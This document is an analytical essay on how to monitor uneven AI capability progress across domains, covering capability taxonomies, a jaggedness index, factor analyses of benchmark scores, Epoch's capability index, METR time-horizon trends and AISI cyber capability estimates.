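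The OECD has since used the scales to measure how exposed occupations are to AI. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares current AI levels with the levels each occupation requires and adds up the differences in a "capability gap". A smaller gap means more exposure. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support has the smallest gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Work that depends on judgement, social interaction or non-standard physical activity has larger gaps. The OECD stresses that the measure does not predict job losses.

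### Occupations and harms

O*NET groups occupations in the United States into job families, such as sales or office and administrative support, and lists the work activities each occupation involves. Workers and job analysts rate how important each activity is to an occupation and what level of it the occupation requires. These ratings describe jobs, so someone has to judge separately how well AI performs each activity.

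Dividing AI capability by occupation is natural for economic questions, and the categories are detailed. But an occupation mixes tasks that AI may learn at very different speeds. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI* (2025) criticises most existing exposure measures for treating occupations as uniform bundles of tasks, and adds that they mostly rely on American data. An occupational list also covers only lawful paid work. The skills a fraudster needs appear under sales or customer service, if at all, and are not marked as dangerous.

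The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that researchers collected from many earlier lists, starts from harms. It has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These groups classify risks rather than what AI systems can do, so a monitor cannot track them directly. "Socioeconomic harms", for example, contains no ability that anyone could test. One capability can also contribute to several harms. Better persuasion would make misinformation more effective and help malicious actors run scams, and it could lead users to depend too heavily on a chatbot. Monitoring therefore first requires a threat model that identifies the abilities behind each harm. A list of harms is useful for checking whether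 a capability list has missed something important, but it contains only harms that somebody has already described.

### A single number for unevenness

Once a monitor has a list of domains, it can describe how uneven a system is across them. Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index, J, does this in a single number. It starts from the system's z-score in each domain (its distance from the human average, in human standard deviations) and limits extreme values to a cut-off of −C or +C, where C might be 3. J is the standard deviation of the resulting values across the N domains:

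J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − average z)² ]

A J of 0 means that the system is equally far above or below people in every domain, and the largest possible value is C. With two domains, J is half the difference between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual puzzles, so its J is (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, so its J is (2.29 − 0.47) ÷ 2 = 0.91. Morris and colleagues read the fall of about 0.6 as a sign that the newer model is smoother.

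That reading depends on which two domains were used. The table below adds invented scores for a third domain, which is writing in one case and robotic manipulation in the other. In writing, both models score close to their own averages. In robotic manipulation, both are so far below people that their scores are at the cut-off of −3.

| Domains included | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro | Conclusion |
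|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, visual puzzles | 1.50 | 0.91 | Smoother |
| The same plus writing (0.5, then 1.4) | 1.23 | 0.74 | Smoother |
| The same plus manipulation (−3, then −3) | 2.05 | 2.19 | More jagged |

With manipulation included, the newer model looks more jagged than the older one, because the other two domains improved and manipulation did not. The models are the same in every row. How the domains are divided also matters. If someone split mathematics into ten branches and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in each, its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.87, because most of the domains would have the same score.

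The index is therefore meaningful only for a fixed list of domains, and even then it is a weak warning signal. Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in the index may be a leading indicator of safety problems, but in their own example the largest gain, in visual puzzles, lowered the index. A surge can also leave it unchanged. If a system stays at the human average in one domain and rises from 1.5 standard deviations below the average to 1.5 above it in another, the index is 0.75 both before and after. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses detail. The z-scores from which they compute the index are much more useful for monitoring.

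### Abilities that no human has

Most of these lists describe human abilities, but AI systems may develop abilities that people do not have. Morris and colleagues describe an "anthropomorphization trap", in which a monitor looking only at human-like attributes may overlook other important skills. Burnell and colleagues mention existing examples, including perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and the direct generation of images. They also note that language models take in text directly, whereas people need a sense such as sight, hearing or touch.

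Burnell and colleagues reply that their taxonomy is a starting point and that later versions will need to find and add such abilities. They have already made one exception by listing text perception separately, because it is so important to current systems. The OECD answers that human abilities change little, so a scale built on them remains usable while AI advances quickly. It leaves abilities beyond the human range to later versions of its scales. It also distinguishes doing what people do, but faster or more accurately, from doing something people cannot do at all. Its scales can accommodate the faster systems, at least in principle, so the objection applies mainly to abilities people lack.

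These replies justify starting with human categories, but promising to revise the list later gives no warning in the meantime. The human baseline also causes a technical problem. If no person can do a task, human scores have no spread to divide by and the z-score becomes infinite. Morris and colleagues foresaw this, which is one reason for the cut-off. But once a domain's score reaches the cut-off, it stays there however much the AI improves, so the abilities that most exceed people's would seem to have stopped improving.

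Monitors can measure the speed of progress without a human baseline by comparing a new system with its predecessor in whatever unit suits the task, such as the distance at which a LiDAR system recognises a pedestrian. Human comparisons are still useful for explaining what a level of performance means. The objection then applies only to which abilities are on the list, and leaving room for newly reported abilities partly answers it.

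### Criteria for a partition

The domains used to monitor AI should together cover all capabilities, stay stable over time, be measurable, and each contain capabilities that advance at similar speeds.

An exhaustive list needs a place for every capability, including physical ones. An "other" category helps only if someone is responsible for looking for things to put in it. Domains should also overlap as little as possible, because otherwise one change can look like several. Hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, shows how hard it is to avoid overlap. The OECD's experts expect it to be solved at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but they place the critical evaluation of knowledge, a closely related skill, at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD says later versions may need to harmonise the two.

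Calculating a growth rate requires at least two comparable readings, so a domain's boundaries need to stay the same between them. Lists of human abilities are the most stable. Occupational lists change with the labour market, and lists of harms grow whenever someone describes a new harm.

A domain is measurable if someone can repeat a test of it and get comparable results. This criterion can conflict with exhaustiveness, because a complete list often has to include domains that lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues and the OECD both report a lack of tests for social ability. A monitor would do better to keep such domains and mark them as unmeasured than to drop them to make its list look well covered, because readers can then see where a surprise could come from.

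The last criterion is that abilities within a domain improve at similar speeds, so that one can stand in for the rest. If three abilities in a domain gain 5, 6 and 7 points in a year, any one of them gives a fair idea of the others. If they gain 0, 2 and 16 points, the average is also 6, but it isn't close to any of the three gains. A monitor can check whether speeds are similar by testing several narrow abilities in each domain on the same pair of older and newer systems. If gains differ as much within domains as between them, the grouping is no better than a random one for finding abilities that can stand in for others.

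| Unit of the partition | Exhaustive | Stable | Measurable now | Similar speed within domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mind | Partly; physical skills often missing | Mostly | Partly; few tests of attention, learning or social cognition | Unknown |
| Abilities used at work | Nearly, for human abilities | Mostly | Partly, with expert judgement | Doubtful; one scale can cover chatbots and robots |
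| Occupations | Lawful paid work only | Less so | Partly, task by task | Unlikely; jobs mix tasks |
| Harms | Known harms only | Less so | Not directly | Unlikely; domains mix abilities |

These lists were not designed around the speed of AI progress. Psychologists grouped abilities by how scores correlate across people, and those correlations may have little to do with what a new training method improves. Grouping domains by speed would also make them unstable, because the groups would shift whenever developers changed their methods. The best compromise is probably to record results for narrow abilities with fixed definitions and report them under ten to twenty broad headings. If the abilities under one heading start to improve at different speeds, a monitor can split the heading and recalculate the earlier figures from the same records.

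## What correlations between benchmark scores show

A broad heading is useful to a monitor only if the abilities under it improve together, and benchmark scores are the largest body of evidence on whether they do. If a single ability, or general factor, determined how AI systems performed on every task, a monitor could track two or three domains and infer the rest. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed a "general intelligence" to explain it. Researchers now use the psychologists' methods to analyze AI models' scores across benchmarks.

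### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a database of benchmark results, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Rank correlation suits benchmarks because scores bunch together near the maximum, which distorts ordinary correlation.

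Epoch found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test. The sample was small, with 17 benchmarks according to Epoch's summary and 15 according to its analysis, and a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included.

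### Components and factors

Principal component analysis summarises many correlated scores in a few numbers. The analyst works through these steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale each column so that all benchmarks vary equally.
2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
3. Find the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation and has no correlation with the first. This is the second component, and so on.

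If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, then

first component's share of the variance = (1 + (K−1)r) ÷ K

If five benchmarks all correlate at 0.7, the first principal component accounts for 3.8 ÷ 5, or 76%, of the variance in standardized scores. With many benchmarks, this share is close to the correlation. A component whose weights are all positive describes how well models do overall, while one with some negative weights describes a contrast between two kinds of task.

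Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics). The second component gives positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on a computer by itself, and negative weights to vision tests and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it and GPT-5 scores lowest, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

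Many models had no score on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are, because the method makes each estimated score follow the pattern of the others.

Even random numbers produce a largest component, so the analyst needs a way to tell a real dimension from noise. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the data with shuffled copies. Shuffling each benchmark's scores separately across models removes any relation between benchmarks but keeps the same set of scores for each one. A component counts as real only if it is larger than almost all of its counterparts in the shuffled copies.

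Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran this test on 19 models and five benchmarks, with 10,000 shuffles. The sizes of the five components add up to about 5. The first component was 4.50, compared with a threshold of 2.06 that the shuffled data stayed below in 95% of cases. The second was 0.35, far below its threshold of 1.48, so the test supported only one dimension. In Epoch's larger dataset, the second component was borderline.

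Principal components mix what the benchmarks share with whatever is peculiar to each one. Factor analysis separates the two by assuming that

score = loading × factor + part unique to the benchmark

with further terms if there are several factors. A benchmark with a loading of 0.8 owes 0.8², or 64%, of its variance to the factor. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and only afterwards gives each factor a name, based on the tasks that load most heavily on it.

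### How many factors

The first factor analyses of language models are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Burnell, Hao and two co-authors (in a separate paper from the later taxonomy of ten faculties) analysed 29 models and found three factors. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance. They described it as achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled learned knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

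Recent studies have found different numbers of factors behind benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and parallel analysis supported five factors.

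Studies differ partly because they use different rules for keeping factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with a size above 1 and aimed to cover 85% of the variance, which is a looser rule than parallel analysis. In a set of six benchmarks that Krakauer examined, the second component had a size of 1.49, which is above 1 but below the 1.92 that parallel analysis required. The choice of tests also matters. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in ten popular benchmarks, which mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and coding, and they regard it as a sign that current tests duplicate one another.

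Their own tests illustrate that standard benchmarks can miss some abilities. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental functions and gave them to ten models. Overall scores on the new tests correlated strongly with the average of 11 standard benchmarks (r = 0.86), but scores on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, were almost uncorrelated with that average (r = 0.09). With only ten models, the true correlation for the puzzles could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result casts doubt on the single factor but doesn't rule it out.

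Factors also do not always correspond to subjects. In the study by Maimon and colleagues, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests but belong to different factors, because GPQA requires scientific reasoning and TriviaQA mostly requires finding evidence in text. Mathematics shares a factor with a summarisation task, apparently because both depend on exactness. Grouping tests by subject may therefore combine abilities that have little in common.

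Kearns argues that the general factor mostly reflects the size of the models. When he fitted an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and models with more parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training) scored higher on it. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once he removed the effect of size. He calls the general factor illusory, which seems too strong, since three-quarters of the average correlation remained. Still, his result shows that scores on different tasks can rise together because developers made the models bigger, and developers can change other things besides size.

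### One scale for general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) expresses this shared movement as one number per model. It relies on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, the statistical model places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on the same scale. The equation is

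expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. With α = 1, a model 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, a model level with it 50%, and a model 1 unit below it 27%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

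Epoch AI's index can give two models comparable values even if they took different tests, provided other models' results link those tests. This makes it possible to follow progress after individual benchmarks saturate. The June 2026 version used 41 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's correlation study, the index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, although this is partly automatic because the index is calculated from them.

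The index summarizes general progress well but is poorly suited to warning of changes in a particular domain. Like a domain average, it can hide a surge in one ability, because its model counts the surge as a departure from the general pattern.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to the scale itself. Scores only show which of two models is better, and how much better depends on the assumed S-curve. A different curve could fit equally well but space the models differently. The essay grants that this matters little for the broad picture, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of models. Its more serious objection is that the tests change with the models. Benchmark designers write new tests to separate the current leaders, so an influx of coding benchmarks tilts the general scale towards models that are good at coding. The essay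 estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Part of the index's acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the new tests, although the essay calls its evidence far from conclusive.

In September 2026 researchers outside Epoch rebuilt the index with four abilities per model instead of one, and added groups of people as test-takers. A single scale cannot place people and models together, because most people solve visual puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on PhD-level science, while many models do the reverse. The four axes, which the researchers named after the benchmarks that define them, were:

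- Fluid Intelligence: abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning: chemistry, biology, physics and advanced mathematics
- Agentic Capabilities: long computer-based tasks, including freelance projects and software engineering
- Legacy QA: older question-answering tests that models have largely mastered

The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the one-dimensional version, by about 1,000 points (plus or minus 33) on a measure of predictive accuracy. Some of that gain may come from the human groups, whose strengths differ from those of the models.

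The evidence for these four axes is weaker than the evidence that there is more than one dimension. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, an average of about six per test-taker. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts do at least as well as non-experts on every ability, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, which had the same axes but placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently, mainly on the agentic axis. The leading models' positions hardly changed.

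### Levels and changes

Every correlation so far compares levels of performance, and levels can correlate simply because newer models are better at everything. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of an effect of its release date, with variance 4, and an independent part with variance 1. Each score then has a variance of 5, and the two share a variance of 4, so

correlation = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

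Removing the effect of release date leaves only the independent parts of the scores, and the correlation between them is 0. A model's mathematics score therefore gives no information about its coding score beyond what its release date gives.

The correlation also depends on how long a period the sample covers, because the variance due to release date grows with the square of that period. If this variance is 4 for models spread evenly over four years, and the remaining variance is 1, the correlation is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. For models from a single year, the variance due to release date is 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2, though the benchmarks are the same. Epoch makes this point about its own data. Scores on the time-horizon measure of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would put the oldest and newest in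 the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Krakauer tested how much of the general factor comes from release date. For each of his five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below it. The line accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. Among the remaining differences, the average correlation was 0.71 and the first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90% in the original scores. Krakauer compares the 0.71 with an original average of 0.82, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For these five, a first component of 90% implies an average closer to 0.88. Release date therefore explains some of the agreement between benchmarks in this sample, but most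 of it remains.

He also analysed groups of models released close together. On the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from April to September 2024, though each period has only seven models. He attributes the fall to developers specialising after a period in which they all relied on larger models and more data. The share fell further, to 64%, on four benchmarks after September 2024, but he presents this only as a description because it comes from four models, too few for parallel analysis.

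These corrected figures still describe levels of performance. They show that a model that is better than expected for its date in mathematics is usually better than expected in science too, perhaps because its developer spent more on it. But a monitor needs to know whether the best available system, when it gains unusually fast in one domain, also gains unusually fast in others. This is ρ in the sampling formula, and none of these studies measures it.

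The levels of two benchmark scores can be highly correlated even when one rises much faster than the other. For example, a score that rises by 1 point every month correlates perfectly with one that rises by 4. In Krakauer's data, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by 9 percentage points a year, while scores on the MATH benchmark rose by 34.

The two kinds of correlation can also be very different. Suppose the best system's score in each of two domains rises by an average of 1 point a quarter, with a standard deviation of 1, and the gains in one domain are unrelated to those in the other. After four years the two series of scores will typically have a correlation of around 0.9 because both have been rising, even though the correlation of the gains is 0. A monitor who used 0.9 as ρ would greatly underestimate the possible gap between the fastest-improving domain and the fastest-improving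 one tracked.

Correlations of changes are harder to measure. A gain is the difference between two readings, so it contains the errors of both. Suppose true quarterly gains have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, and each reading has an error variance of 0.5. The measured gains then have a variance of 2 and a correlation of only 0.25. Three years of quarterly readings also provide only 12 gains per domain, and with so few, an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. Pooling many pairs of domains would help, and so would testing successive leading systems with the same version of each benchmark. Saturated benchmarks have to be left out.

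No statistical correction can account for domains that have no benchmark, since they are missing from the table of scores. Adding even one test can change the result. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, to his five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to about 62%, though part of this drop may reflect the smaller sample, since only nine models had all six scores. A general factor directly describes only the benchmarks that people chose to build and run.

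### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch proposes two explanations for the general factor, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for progress on all fronts.

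In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise in test scores without any general ability. If each test draws on a random 60 of 100 small, unrelated abilities, any two tests share 36 on average. Their scores then correlate at about 0.6, and an analyst would find one strong factor. Krakauer notes that language models may be a similar case because developers train them on largely the same internet text.

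The two worlds differ most in what they predict for domains that nobody measures.

| | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured domain that no developer works on | Rises with the rest | Stays nearly flat |
| Unmeasured domain that a developer starts to work on | Rises little faster than before | Can surge while other scores barely move |
| Information from a few indicators | Much, once each domain's difficulty is known | Little outside the tracked domains |

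In the contingent world the danger comes from the second row, since a developer can buy training data for a new domain without telling anyone. But a few indicators would not be enough in a deep world either. Under the ECI's equation, with α = 1, the expected score in a domain of difficulty 5 goes from under 1% to about 5% as general capability rises from 0 to 2, and from 27% to 73% as it rises from 4 to 6. Capability grows by the same amount both times, but the score barely changes the first time and jumps the second. To foresee the jump, a monitor would need to test the domain at least once or twice to learn its difficulty, even if one factor governed everything.

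The evidence for the contingent view is mixed. Epoch AI thinks Claudiness supports it a little, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but notes that the training could still generalise well. Epoch's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives examples that count against the contingent view. AI systems have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably did not train them on. In a test of building large software packages, they do nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in common ones. It is unclear how far such generalisation extends to tasks that are hard to check, and Epoch still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question.

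Some existing results fit neither extreme. Kearns left out each of his 19 tasks in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used these estimates to predict scores on the missing task. He fitted the predictions to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and tested them on the top 20%. The error was about seventy times larger for a task on working out when someone was free than for one on reading a table of penguins. In a purely deep world the errors should be more even, although differences in how noisy the tasks are could explain some of the spread.

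Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which models cannot have seen in training, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. It points out that outsiders do not know what the training data contain, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for a model. It also points out that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract attention, so the well-known ones are not a fair sample. A monitor could reduce this second problem by choosing the domains before seeing any scores and publishing the results whatever they are.

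An even more direct test would be to add a large amount of training data for one domain and keep everything else the same. The deep view would predict similar gains in unrelated domains, while the contingent view would predict gains in that domain and little elsewhere. Developers are in the best position to run this experiment because only they know what they changed. When a developer announces a specialised focus, outsiders can try a weaker version by comparing two releases of the same model, but they cannot rule out other changes made at the same time.

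## How fast different domains have advanced

Comparing rates of progress across domains requires a common unit, because five points on a coding test and five points on a driving test measure different things. Time horizons provide one, since almost any task can be measured by how long it takes people. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 for software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended it to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using scores that were already public.

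### Putting nine benchmarks on one scale

The method assumes that a model's chance of success falls steadily as tasks get longer. Let t be the time a task takes a skilled person, h the model's 50% time horizon and β a number that sets how steeply success falls. Then

ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

If a task is as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is 0 and the model has a 50% chance of success. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, which is about 1.8 when β is 0.6, the average for METR's own tasks. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then complete 77% of tasks that take a person 25 minutes and 23% of tasks that take 400 minutes. On multiple-choice questions, METR also allows for lucky guesses.

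When scores exist for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR estimates h and β together. For many benchmarks, only an overall score is public. Many pairs of h and β fit that score equally well, so METR assumes that β is 0.6 and searches for the h that reproduces the score.

This shortcut causes little error when the score is near 50%, but it matters a great deal at higher scores. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 30 minutes and a model completes 80% of them. The model's horizon is 2.5 hours if β is 0.6, 67 minutes if β is 1.2, and 12 hours if β is 0.3. METR ran into this on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The true slope there is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut made the horizon appear to grow faster than it did. The shortcut was more accurate on METR's own tasks, where its estimates were usually within 25% of the original method's.

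Some of the human times are also rough estimates. For MATH, a set of competition problems, one METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions. For LiveCodeBench, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his memory of preparing for job interviews.

Self-driving needed a different method. METR used the average driving time between disengagements, when a human takes over from Tesla's driving software. The data came from a website that combines surveys with tracking apps. If failures come at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is that average multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. A car that averages an hour between disengagements would then have a horizon of about 42 minutes.

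A few domains did not fit the scale. On Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Video length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and any horizon calculated from it would be meaningless. Someone monitoring video understanding needs another indicator, such as accuracy.

### Speeds in early 2025

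METR found that the leading models of early 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and that these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Mathematics was among the fastest domains, with the horizon on a mock AIME competition doubling about every three months.

Horizons for computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. Poor tools may explain part of the lag, since more than 75% of the failures examined on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, involved clicking in the wrong place. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure.

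Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, it grows by about half in a year, while a domain that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold. METR cautions that Waymo, which does not publish the data needed to measure its horizon, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The 20-month figure therefore applies only to Tesla, and the best self-driving system may have improved at a different rate.

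These speeds give a first estimate of σ√(1−ρ), the domain-specific spread in the sampling formula. Doubling times of 3 months for mathematics, 4 for METR's own software tasks and 20 for Tesla amount to 4, 3 and 0.6 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the same spread held across twenty domains, someone monitoring five at random should expect the fastest of the twenty to outpace the fastest of the five by 0.70 × 1.7, or 1.2 doublings a year, which is a factor of about 2.3 a year.

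Three domains are too few to rely on, and excluding Tesla would cut the spread to 0.7. The calculation is still useful because it doesn't need a separate estimate of ρ, which benchmark correlations don't provide.

### Software and AI research since then

In January 2026, METR re-estimated its software horizons with 228 tasks instead of 170. On the new set, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Switching to the new set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

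Soon afterwards, the best models became too strong for the tasks to measure reliably. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that METR's time-horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the figure for a rival model released two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the two-month change could have been anything from a slight fall to an elevenfold rise. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because errors partly cancel when models are compared on the same tasks. Correcting a modelling mistake in March 2026 lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks new models, has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

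The time-horizon scale may also exaggerate progress in some parts of the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

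On METR's new tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a time horizon of about 5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, a difference of six doublings. About 2.6 of those doublings fall within the flat range, where the horizon can grow quickly without an equally large gain in ability, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 may be an artefact of the scale. The horizon for computer use was only a minute or two in early 2025. If it follows the same pattern, it could also have grown quickly through this range.

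METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks begin to measure judgement, which the earlier suite left out, but METR will need to repeat them to find out how fast it is improving.

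Progress looks less even in data from inside AI companies than it does on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

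Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the horizon at 80% success on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks) and nine minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend suggests. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

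A rough calculation from OpenAI's figures shows how both sides could be partly right. Applying METR's formula to the two length bands, with the middle of each band as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 130 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. The 80% figures are less certain, since they extrapolate from tasks of two hours or more. Even so, a domain's speed of progress is hard to interpret without knowing the success rate used to measure it, and the higher success rate matters more for work where errors have serious consequences.

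Past rates of progress may also understate future ones if AI speeds up its own development. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the index behind this estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real gain.

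Outsiders can't closely examine the basis for this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Cyber, mathematics, science and computer use

METR's 2025 comparison did not cover cyber skills, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures them in two ways. Its narrow tasks test single skills, such as finding a particular kind of flaw, at four levels of difficulty. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack.

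AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of narrow cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI does not yet know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

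Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network from start to finish, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The AI Safety Institute noted that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks.

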